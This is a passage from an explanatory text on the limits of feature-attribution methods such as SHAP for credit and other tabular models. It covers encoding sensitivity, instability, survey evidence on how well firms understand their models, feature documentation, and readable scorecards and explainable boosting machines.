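The conventions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal convention draws x₁ from everybody, which gives an average prediction of 0. Learning x₂ therefore never changes the prediction, while learning x₁ raises it by 1 in either order, so x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The conditional convention draws x₁ only from people whose x₂ is 1. Their x₁ is always 1 too, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole 1, and each feature's average credit is 0.5.

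The credits of 1 and 0 show which inputs the model's calculation uses, while the equal credits show which columns carry information about the prediction. These are, respectively, the interventional and observational versions that Chen and colleagues compared.

This example is adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, in which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal convention is the right one. They treat the entries in a row as causes of the program's output. Someone can change one entry without changing the others, so an entry's effect on the output does not depend on how features occur together in real people. They also object that the conditional convention can give credit to a column that the model ignores. The original SHAP proposal of 2017 defined the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one because that was easier to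 compute. Janzing and colleagues warned other researchers not to "improve" this approximation.

Their argument is convincing for anyone who wants to know what the program does. But marginal credits also depend on the model's weights, which can be arbitrary. A model with weights of 3 on x₁ and −2 on x₂ makes the same prediction for every real person as a model that uses x₁ alone. Its marginal credits are 3 and −2, while its conditional credits are still 0.5 and 0.5. The two models differ only on rows where the entries contradict each other, and only the marginal credits reflect this difference, which matters if one bureau later changes its rules.

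### Binning age and regrouping race

A feature's credit also depends on how the builder encodes it. Suppose a model adds 50 percentage points of risk for applicants under 35 and 40 points for two or more missed payments. Ana is 34 and has missed at least two payments, so her predicted risk is 90 per cent. The tool compares her with a background of four people: Ana herself and three others, aged 41, 44 and 58, with no missed payments. Age adds an average of 12.5 points across the four, so Ana's credit for age is 50 − 12.5 = 37.5 points. Missed payments add an average of 10, so her credit for them is 40 − 10 = 30 points, and age ranks first.

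The lender now groups ages into "under 50" and "50 and over" before running SHAP, and replaces each age with its group's median, so Ana's age becomes 41. The model has not changed, but nobody now counts as under 35, so the credit for age falls to zero and missed payments rank first. Her predicted risk falls to 40 per cent, which is still high enough for the lender to refuse her.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, looked for such effects in data on Virginia residents from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. They used one dataset, with 46,144 people and 8 features, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used another, with 25,524 people and 16 features, to predict whether a person had public health insurance. The researchers one-hot encoded the categorical features and trained boosted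 trees with XGBoost.

In one example from the income data, they kept the model fixed and changed only one person's age and the ages in the background data. They divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell from first to fifth place in that person's explanation. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the example's caption gives age's credit as 0.99 before the change and 0.37 after, while the text gives the original credit as −0.59. The paper also describes the drop as five positions, although it is four.

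Age's rank changed more when Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on the binned ages. It moved by as much as 20 places for some people, and where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five. The income data has only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. A model trained on coarser ages could also use age less, so these results may reflect a change in the model as well as in how the tool explains it. Age became more important again when the model was given more and narrower ranges.

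They also retrained the model with race encoded as one category against all the others, and the average importance of race fell whichever category they singled out. When the encoding separated Asian people from everyone else, race was the top feature for far fewer people than before, but its average credit among those people was higher.

In the experiments with a fixed model, putting White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another greatly reduced the importance assigned to race in both datasets, nearly to zero in the insurance data. (One passage implies that the model was retrained, but the description of the experiments says it stayed fixed.) Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White was a strong signal on its own, which the merger diluted. Another likely reason is that most people then shared one value, so replacing one person's race with another's usually changed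 nothing. For 98 per cent of people, the credits still added up to the outcome the model had originally predicted, so checking their total would rarely have revealed the change.

In the fixed-model results, as in Ana's case, SHAP's explanations differ because they describe predictions for two different rows, the original and an altered one, though the model often makes the same decision for both. This distinction matters little to someone who receives only the finished explanation, which does not show that anyone altered the row. A company could alter its data in this way to make a protected characteristic look unimportant. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine how a company prepared its data, as well as the model and its explanations.

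One-hot encoding causes a further difficulty, even without regrouping. A table may record smoking in two columns, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no", which contain the same fact. For a non-smoker, an explanation could assign high credit to both columns, or high credit to one and little to the other. Hwang and colleagues dealt with this by adding up the credits of all the columns for each feature.

### What the credits cannot show

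The credit for income compares Ana's prediction with predictions for the background, which may include nobody with an income close to hers. So even if the credit is large and positive, changing her income might not lower her predicted risk. The table gives the predicted risks of two invented models that use only income, with a background of two people who earn 1,000 and 3,000 euros.

| Predicted risk (per cent) at an income of | 1,000 | 2,100 (Ana) | 2,200 | 3,000 |
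|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 35 | 10 |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

Income's credit is 30 − 10 = 20 points in both models. But if Ana earned another 100 euros a month, her predicted risk would rise in model A and fall in model B.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the credit that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

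The theorem concerns someone who sees only the credits and must decide between two descriptions of the model near a particular person, such as whether its prediction rises or falls with income. For any decision rule, the chance of recognising a rising model and the chance of recognising a falling one add up to no more than 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model reacts to a feature at all, so a credit of zero does not show that the feature has no effect.

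The result requires only mild assumptions: the feature can take many values, the background includes someone outside the range of interest, and the family of models is flexible enough for predictions to bend between that range and that person's value, as ordinary neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, where the credits identify the weights.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the credits mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that the methods could also fail on average. They cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry requirements had no effect on the results. The theorem shows that the values alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

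*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions. It also proves a positive result for attributions that credit whole groups of features.

A different objection is that SHAP can rank features in the wrong order even when calculated exactly. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no features and four equally common cases.

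| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

This person has a 1 in both columns, so the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0.75. It is 1 when only x₁ is known and 1.25 when only x₂ is known. Adding x₁ first raises the expected prediction by 0.25, and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so its average credit is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the expected prediction by 0.5, and adding it second leaves it unchanged, so its average credit is 0.25. The calculation therefore gives all the credit to x₂. Yet changing x₂ makes no difference while x₁ stays at 1, which suggests that x₁ should get all the credit.

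The arithmetic is right. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the expected prediction, which for x₁ is zero on average. But people who read a list of important features want to know which ones decided the outcome, and here the list would give them the wrong one. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the error to the value function rather than the Shapley formula. They replace the expected prediction with a measure of whether the prediction stays the same. In a simple version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, which gives x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0. They report that their new definitions avoid the error in all the known examples of this kind, and that one simple change to the existing software removes some of the errors with almost no loss of speed. *Building a Bridge Between the Shapley Value, Prime Implicants and Counterfactual Explanations*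 (Willot, 2026) examines the theoretical connection between Shapley values and such guarantees.

### Running the tool again

SHAP programs that use random samples can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused applicant from a German credit dataset. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another run on the same model, they were savings, current account status and credit history.

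To see how common this is, they explained each prediction five times, each time with a different random background of 100 rows. For one type of neural network, the leading feature stayed first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs on two small datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes. On a credit dataset with 45,000 people, it stayed first in only 70 per cent. Choosing the background rows by a more sophisticated method raised this to 80 per cent.

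The credits changed little between runs. When several features have nearly equal credits, a small change can reorder them, so the credits can look stable by a measure of numerical differences while the top of the list keeps changing. Even confident predictions could have unstable explanations.

Using a few typical rows as the background, a common shortcut, made the runs agree much better with one another, but the explanations often differed from those based on all the training data. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than the study's threshold in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent when the background was random rows.

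The study recommends running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary, which can be slow. In one test, a single run explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long. Exact methods for tree models avoid this random variation if the lender always uses the same background data, but the choice of background data still affects how much credit each feature gets.

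Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, tested how stable SHAP explanations are when a person's feature values change slightly. For each person, a program generated plausible similar people for whom the model would predict the other outcome. It ran from several random starting points, removed duplicates and kept the nearest matches. The researchers then measured how much each feature's credit changed between the person and these neighbours, using the same background for all of them. They applied the test to logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of tree model on four datasets often used in fairness research. Small, realistic changes could shift the credits a lot. The researchers also compared groups of people, since explanations could be less stable for one group than for another.

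Some of that movement is necessary. If two similar people get different predictions, their credits must differ, because they add up to different totals. The test is more informative when it compares features or groups at a similar distance from the point where the prediction changes. Käsbohrer and colleagues report that distance alongside their results.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), a position paper from image research, argues that nobody should call a model's explanations stable after testing only one attribution method. The same caution seems sensible for tabular data, since split importance, shuffling and SHAP each have their own sources of variation.

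### What attributions do reliably

Attribution tools are much better at showing that a model uses a feature than at showing that it does not. If a model ignores a column, shuffling the column cannot change the error, no tree splits on it, and its exact marginal SHAP credit is zero. A nonzero result therefore proves that the model uses the column, but a zero does not prove that the model ignores it, as the example from Létoffé and colleagues shows.

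This makes the tools useful for finding leakage. If the lender's table includes the number of debt-collection calls, which start only after a borrower stops paying, a model will rely heavily on that column, and all three measures will normally rank it far above every other column. Random variation between runs matters little because it mostly reorders features with similar credits. The lender can find the problem by looking at the top of the ranking instead of checking when each of 5,000 columns was filled in.

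The tool only identifies the column, and somebody who knows the business has to recognise why it predicts so well. The problem is harder to spot if calls, reminder letters and late fees all leak the outcome, because the tool may split the importance among them, so that each looks fairly ordinary.

Giving a group of related features a single credit would help with this. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* proves that attribution methods disagree because of interactions between groups. If features that interact are in the same group, the methods agree. In the fraud example, the card and the phone would get 4 points together, and nobody would have to decide how to divide them. The explanation would be less detailed, though, and a model with hundreds of interacting features might need very large groups.

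Another repair is to choose a more relevant background. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) compares a refused applicant with similar people the model would accept, such as the 100 nearest, and adds the direction in which each feature would have to change. On three public datasets, this gave better guidance for changing the prediction than other attribution methods did, by the paper's own measure. The method would compare Ana with accepted applicants much like her, which is closer to what she wants to know than a comparison with the average applicant. But she still could not tell from the credits how much more she would have to earn.

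The lender can answer that question without an attribution tool. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly. The lender could enter Ana's row with an income of 2,200 euros, then 2,300, and so on, and see where the decision changes. Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's model the same way, changing one trait at a time. This is easy for one feature, but trying every combination of 20 values for each of five features would take 3.2 million runs, and many of the rows would again describe people who could not exist.

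## What builders and users of models know about them

Rerunning the model with a higher income in Ana's row requires access to the model, and interpreting the result requires knowing what the columns record. Many people who build, buy or use predictive models lack that access or that knowledge.

Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some models secret, to protect a business or stop people from gaming the system. Most people lack the training to understand a model even when it is published. Even experts with full access cannot understand some models, because these combine so many features in ways that do not resemble human reasoning.

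One of her examples is a spam filter that gives each word in an email a weight. A person recognises a common scam by its story, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it. The filter only adds up the weights of separate words. Somebody who reads those weights knows what the filter calculates, but the weights are not the kind of reasons a person would give. A regulator can order a company to open its model to auditors, and schools can teach more people to program, but neither makes thousands of weights easier to follow.

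An organisation can also simply lose the record of what a column means. Rotterdam ran its model itself but could not say what the code 0 in the language column stood for. To find out, the city would have had to find whoever defined the code or compare old records to work out its meaning. Greater openness, staff training or a simpler model would not have supplied the answer.

### What British financial firms report

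*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by two British financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 86 per cent of the 196 firms that responded used AI. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for systems from other companies.

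Most firms relied on the seller's assurances and on contracts for the systems they bought. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts the share at 81 per cent for highly material systems, the ones with the largest effect on a firm's business or customers. Other companies supplied 39 per cent of all reported systems, but 53 per cent of the highly material ones. Many firms therefore probably lack detailed knowledge of some of the systems that matter most to them.

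A lender whose contract obliges the seller to give notice of changes or pay for damage may still not know whether a column called "affordability" takes rent into account. Lewis Silkin reports that firms increasingly negotiate for information about training data and a model's behaviour and limitations. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American bank supervisors accepted that a seller might not let a bank see its code. They advised banks in that position to rely more on testing how changes to the inputs affect the results and on comparing the results with those of other models.

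The 2026 figures cover far more than models of tabular data, since generative AI made up 56 per cent of the reported systems. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), is more informative about credit and fraud models. Gradient-boosted trees were the most common type, with 32 per cent of all uses, followed by transformers with 10 per cent. Of the 118 firms that answered, 75 per cent used AI and another 10 per cent planned to within three years. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 46 per cent said they only partly understood their AI, and 34 per cent said they understood it completely. According to the report, the lack of full understanding was largely due to models bought from other companies.

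Some of those answers must have come from firms that were still only planning to use AI. It is also impossible to tell whether understanding improved between the two surveys, because firms rated their own understanding in 2024, whereas the 2026 figures describe what firms rely on. Legal 500 adds that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings in 2026 are based on the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

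In 2024, 81 per cent of the firms using AI had some method for explaining their models. Feature importance was the most common, at 72 per cent, followed by SHAP at 64 per cent. These are apparently shares of all firms using AI. If they cover only the firms that had an explanation method, the shares of all firms using AI are about 58 and 52 per cent. The figures measure how many firms had the tools, not how well their staff understood the results.

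Surveys like these record what firms believe or are willing to say about themselves. Firms have little reason to tell their regulator falsely that they only partly understand a system, so those admissions are fairly credible. Claims of complete understanding are weaker evidence because the survey did not test them. The gap between 77 and 24 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because any firms that exaggerate probably do so about both kinds of system, though perhaps more about their own work.

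Participation was also voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) explains, so firms with poor records may have declined. The percentage of firms is a poor guide to the percentage of systems, because the ten largest users among the respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems.

Knowledge of a model can also be divided among many people inside a firm. In 2024, 84 per cent of the firms using AI had somebody responsible for their overall approach to it, but most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for individual uses and their results. An executive can be accountable for a credit model without knowing how it treats a blank field. Firms also expected a growing risk from "hidden" models embedded in other products. Firms may not know they have these models, and so cannot include them when reporting how well they understand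 the AI they use.

In a stricter survey, researchers would show a team one applicant's data, ask how the score would change if the applicant's income rose by 100 euros, and then run the model to check the answer. Some studies of data scientists have come closer to this.

### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a dataset to see whether data scientists would find them. The data came from a US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants used either SHAP or an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can inspect each one. Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and then surveyed another 197.

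In one of the faults, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model learned that people aged exactly 38 were unusually likely to earn a lot, so its results for age had a spike at 38. The most likely explanation for such a spike is that somebody filled in missing values. In another fault, two columns recorded the same facts about education.

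Participants often took the charts at face value, or thought up a reason why a suspicious pattern might be real. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists trust these tools too much and misuse them.

The participants were working with somebody else's data, and they might have recognised a strange spike in their own company's records. But a data scientist who takes over a colleague's model starts from much the same position. The finding is more worrying for an additive model than for SHAP, because people misread the additive model's curves even though those curves are its exact calculation.

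In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied what practitioners do when two attribution methods explain the same prediction differently. They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. The interviewees said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, ranked the same features differently, or gave a feature opposite signs.

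In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Some chose a method because they preferred its theory or because it was newer. Others chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. In most answers, practitioners either used a rule of thumb or admitted that they did not know how to decide.

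Choosing an explanation by intuition defeats its purpose, because an explanation that people accept only when they already agree with it cannot correct a mistake. Some disagreements can be settled in a better way. For example, a lender can choose between the two versions of Shapley values by deciding whether it wants to know about the model's calculation or about its data. The samples in these studies are too small to show how common each habit is.

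Often only a model's engineers see explanations of its predictions, and they can misread them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations and found that most of the explanation tools in use served engineers looking for errors in a model, not the people affected by its predictions. Engineers can catch many errors this way, such as a column that leaks the outcome and appears at the top of a feature-importance ranking. But if applicants, who know their own circumstances, never see the explanation, a misunderstanding within the team may go uncorrected.

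### How features pile up

Even a team that reads its charts correctly can lose track of why its model uses particular columns. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, describes how this happens. Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The paper counts features that bring little benefit as one such debt and describes four ways they get into a model.

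- *Legacy features* were useful when somebody added them. Newer columns have since made them redundant, but they remain in the model.
- *Bundled features* arrive as a group. A team in a hurry tests ten new columns together, sees an improvement and keeps all ten, although two of them may account for it.
- *Marginal features* each improve accuracy by a tiny amount, which may not justify the work of maintaining them.
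- *Correlated features* go together in the data, although only one has a direct connection with the outcome. Training may give the weight to the other one, and predictions suffer if the correlation later disappears.

Sculley and colleagues use a hypothetical shop to show that a column can seem obsolete to the staff and still affect a model's predictions. The shop changes its product numbers and, for convenience, gives its model both the old and the new ones. New products have only a new number, but the model continues to use the old numbers for older products. A year later, a programmer who sees no purpose in the old numbers deletes the code that fills them in.

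They recommend regularly leaving out each feature in turn, retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. For a model like Rotterdam's, with 315 features, each round means retraining it 315 times. Two identical columns will both look useless in this test, so the team should delete only one and then run the test again.

Removing or improving a column also changes what the other columns do. Sculley and colleagues call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a lender wants to predict how much money an applicant has left at the end of the month. It has two estimates of this amount, one from the application form and one that a supplier works out from bank statements. In suitable units, the true amounts have a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Each estimate equals the true amount plus an independent error, with variance *v*₁ for the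 form and *v*₂ for the supplier. If all the amounts are measured from their average, the best linear model gives the form a weight of

(1/v₁) / (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

and the supplier's estimate a weight calculated in the same way, with 1/v₂ on top.

| Supplier's estimate | Weight on the form | Weight on the supplier | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As noisy as the form (both variances 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
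| Improved (variance 0.25) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Removed | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |

The form is equally accurate in all three rows, but its weight ranges from 0.17 to 0.50. If a team recorded the form's weight as 0.33, that record would be wrong once the supplier improved its product and the lender retrained the model.

An improvement can do harm if the lender does not retrain the model. Suppose the improved estimates are all 200 euros too low. Training compensates by adding a constant to every prediction. If the supplier then corrects the mistake without telling anyone, the model will overestimate everybody's spare money by 0.67 × 200, or about 133 euros. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a team prevent this by using a fixed version of its supplier's data until it has tested the new one, though the fixed version gradually goes out of date.

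They also warn about *undeclared consumers*, which are other systems that use a model's output without the builders' knowledge. The lender's debt-collection department might start using the risk score to decide which customers to phone first. If these calls lead some people to pay on time, the score affects the outcomes used to train the lender's next model. The builders would see default rates change and have no record that explains why.

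### A column called "tenure"

A column can lose its meaning through a series of reasonable decisions. In an invented case, an analyst at Ana's lender buys credit bureau data on how many months each applicant has lived at their current address, and names the column "tenure". The bureau cannot find 6 per cent of applicants, so she enters 0 for them and explains this in a comment in her code. The others average 30 months. Logistic regression gives the column a weight of −0.02, so each extra month slightly lowers the score.

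Two years later she leaves. The only description of the column in the lender's list is "tenure, months". Her successor assumes this means time in the current job, as "tenure" often does in an office. The predictions stay the same, but his explanations of them are wrong. He might tell a colleague that a customer's score is high because she has just changed jobs, when she has just moved house.

The lender then switches to a cheaper bureau. The new one leaves the entry blank for people it cannot find, and the program that imports the data replaces blanks with the average of the other entries. For simplicity, suppose that the new bureau cannot find the same people the old one couldn't, and that everyone else's entry is unchanged.

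| For an applicant neither bureau can find | Old bureau | New bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Entry under "tenure" | 0 | 30 |
| Contribution to the score | 0 | −0.6 |
| Predicted risk, if the rest of the score is −1.0 | 27 per cent | 17 per cent |
| SHAP credit for "tenure", compared with all applicants | +0.56 | 0 |
| Average of the whole column | 28.2 | 30 |

The predicted risk falls by 10 percentage points, although nothing about the applicant has changed. A routine check of the column's average would show a rise of 1.8 months, which is easy to dismiss. Counting the zeros would reveal the problem, but the successor would have no reason to count them unless he knew what 0 used to mean. SHAP describes the calculation correctly both times. Before the switch, it would have shown that "tenure" raised the applicant's score, and he would have assumed that the applicant had started a job recently. After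 the switch, the column no longer appears in the explanation.

If people without a file do default more often, the lender will now lend to too many of them. It may not find out for two years, because it follows borrowers for that long before recording the target. None of Burrell's three sources of opacity applies here. The lender has full access to the model, both analysts are competent, and each column has a single weight.

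Firms seem better prepared for problems that exist before a model goes into use than for changes like this one. Lewis Silkin reports that in 2026, human approval and supplier checks before deployment were common, while continued monitoring and periodic review were much less so. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 87 per cent of firms had procedures for managing changes to their data, but only 16 per cent had procedures specific to AI. A general procedure would record that the lender had changed its bureau, but it might not require anyone to compare how the two bureaus record a person who is missing from their files.

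Losses of this kind also happen outside finance. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health and farming in India, the United States and several African countries. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes growing damage later. One medical robotics project lost four months of data because the data lacked descriptions and collaborators had changed the layout without understanding it.

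### Teams that keep track

Some organisations know their features well. The Google advertising system that McMahan and colleagues described used thousands of input signals, such as the words in an advert, in hundreds of models, and many developers worked on them separately. Google kept a central index of which models used which signals. When somebody replaced a signal, the index showed which models still used the old version, and the teams responsible were alerted to test the new one. The index also marked signals that no model still used, so that engineers could delete their code and data.

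With such an index, the shop's programmer would have known not to delete the old product numbers. It helps less with a column like "tenure", because it can show that a model uses the column but not what a zero in it means. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes a written record of such details, in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions, including how they collected the data, what they did about missing values and who will maintain the dataset. The answers are useful only if somebody updates them when a supplier changes, and whoever does that work sees no improvement in accuracy from it.

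Tests can make up for some missing records. Nubank found a leak by comparing current payment data with older copies, which did not require anyone to remember how the database works.

People who do not build models hold much of the remaining knowledge. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that people in different roles often came to understand a model together, by comparing their ideas of how it worked. At Ana's lender, the analyst might know that the model's scores for some applicants suddenly fell, while a loan officer knows that recent immigrants usually have no file at the bureau, and they would have to combine what they know to explain the change.

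A builder can know every feature in a model without knowing which ones drive its predictions. Samuel wrote all the features for his checkers program himself, but the feature with the largest weight kept changing.

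## Fewer and more readable features, and the duty to give reasons

Builders who want to know what drives a model's predictions can use fewer features, choose ones with clear meanings, and combine them in a way a person can check by hand. Lenders and public agencies have another reason to do this, because the law sometimes requires them to explain a refusal.

### What makes a feature readable

A feature needs more than a clear name to be readable. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on five projects in which they built or explained models for people without training in machine learning, including child-welfare workers, heart surgeons and satellite operators. Confusion about the features was a major obstacle in all five. They also reviewed 106 papers that mention "interpretable features", only 30 of which gave even a brief definition. They therefore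 split the idea into separate properties.

| Property | Meaning | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | uses words or codes the reader knows | "x12" |
| Human-worded | phrased as the reader would say it | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | refers to something real that the reader can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | the reader has grounds to think it is related to the target | parents' missing dates of birth |
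| Trackable | leads back to the raw data | an estimated value that nobody has marked as estimated |
| Simulatable | the reader could recalculate it | "test grade over time", which could be a slope or a difference |

Developers mostly need features that the model can process and that predict well. People who act on a prediction or are affected by it usually need the properties in the table, though which ones they need varies by field. The surgeons distrusted averages and wanted to see the original heart-rate signal. Teachers of online courses instead preferred a single feature, called "participation", that combined several counts of student activity.

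The child-welfare project shows that a readable feature can still confuse people. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes work with a county in Colorado whose staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, usually after five to ten minutes of discussion. A lasso with 461 features gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The explanations were in plain English but included entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One worker objected that two missing dates of birth lowered the predicted risk, because she could not imagine how they would protect a child. The feature may still have predicted well, perhaps because the agency had fuller records on families it already knew.

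Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, quotes Zytek as saying that her team retrained the child-welfare model using only features that met its definitions, and that the loss of performance was "almost negligible". The 2022 paper gives no figure for this loss. Zytek (2023), in the lecture slides *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, calls the trade-off between performance and interpretability "(mostly) a myth", also without a figure from the project. The claim is plausible, since small models have often matched large ones on similar problems, but these sources don't show how much accuracy the county would have lost. The 2022 paper warns that restricting the features can reduce performance and hide unexpected patterns.

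Rewording features for an explanation can also hide important information. A developer could combine race with several other columns under the heading "socioeconomic factors", and the reader would not see how much race mattered.

### A small scorecard

Scorecards are the oldest readable models in lending. To build one, a lender divides each feature into bands, gives every band its own column, and fits a logistic regression. It then rescales the weights and rounds them to whole points. Suppose Ana's lender wants 20 points to double the odds of repayment. Since logistic regression adds up logarithms of odds, the lender multiplies each weight by 20/ln 2, or about 29, and reverses the sign so that more points mean less risk. This is the invented result:

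| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | none 70, one 45, two or more 20 |
| Monthly income in euros | under 1,500: 10; 1,500 to 2,499: 25; 2,500 to 3,999: 45; 4,000 or more: 80 |
| Time in current job | under one year 20, one to four years 35, five years or more 60 |
| Housing | owns 40, lives with family 25, rents 15 |

Ana has two missed payments, earns 2,100 euros, has just started a new job and rents. She gets 20 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 80 points, and the lender requires 140. Anyone can check the sum by hand. An applicant with no missed payments gets 50 more points than one with two, which multiplies the odds of repayment by 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

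The lender also has to tell Ana why it refused her. A common way to find these reasons, called *reason codes*, is to subtract her points for each feature from the maximum for that feature and report the largest gaps. The lender could instead compare her with the average applicant, or with the average applicant who just passed. Suppose the average applicant has 60, 40, 40 and 25 points for the four features, and the average applicant who just passed has 56, 30, 35 and 21.

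| Feature | Ana's points | Gap to the maximum | Gap to the average applicant | Gap to those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 50 | 40 | 36 |
| Income | 25 | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| Time in job | 20 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Housing | 15 | 25 | 10 | 6 |

The model, the row and the decision are the same in every column, but if the lender states two reasons, the first method gives income and missed payments, while the other two give missed payments and time in her job. Income falls from first place to third or last because few applicants earn the 4,000 euros needed to reach the maximum.

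The choice of income bands also affects which reasons Ana is given. Suppose the lender merges the two top bands and gives the new band 55 points, roughly the average of the old ones. Ana still has 80 points in total, but her gap to the maximum for income shrinks from 55 to 30. Her two main reasons by that method are now missed payments and time in her job. Income disappears from her letter, even though the lender changed only how it scores people who earn far more than she does.

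These gaps are closely related to SHAP, whose results also depend on the comparison group and the encoding. When a score is a sum of separate parts, the gap to the average applicant equals, apart from its sign, the marginal SHAP credit with all applicants as the background. A readable model therefore removes uncertainty about the calculation, but the lender still has to choose whom to compare Ana with.

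The choice of comparison group caused trouble in the Colorado project, where the explanations compared each child with the average in a database of abuse and neglect cases. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reports that three past referrals could therefore appear to lower a child's risk. A child-welfare worker would probably compare the child with children in general, for whom three referrals would be alarming.

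### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A scorecard jumps by 20 points when income passes 2,500 euros and ignores every difference within a band. An *additive model* replaces the bands with curves:

score = constant + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(income) + f₃(time in job) + …

Each function depends on one feature, so the lender can plot it and read off how much any income adds to the score. A given income adds the same amount for everybody, whatever their other entries. If that is too restrictive, the builder can add a function of two features, such as f(card location, phone location) in the fraud example, and show it as a grid of colours. Plots of functions of three or more features soon become unreadable.

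An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) learns these curves with small decision trees. It trains in four stages.

1. The program cuts each numerical feature into many narrow bins, often hundreds.
2. It fits a tiny tree to the errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the score. It does the same with the second feature, then the third, and so on through the table.
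3. It repeats the whole cycle thousands of times, then adds up all the trees for each feature. Because each tree used a single feature, the total is a single curve.
4. It looks for pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors most, and trains a function for each of the best pairs in the same way.

Ordinary boosted trees mix several features within a tree, so nobody can separate each feature's contribution afterwards. An EBM can store each curve as a table, and it predicts by looking up one number per feature or pair of features and adding them.

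The small steps and the fixed cycle prevent the model from assigning the whole effect to the first of two correlated features. If two credit bureaus supplied identical reports, an EBM would assign about half of the effect to each, so either curve alone would understate how much missed payments matter.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A neural network predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another team had trained a model on the same data that produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

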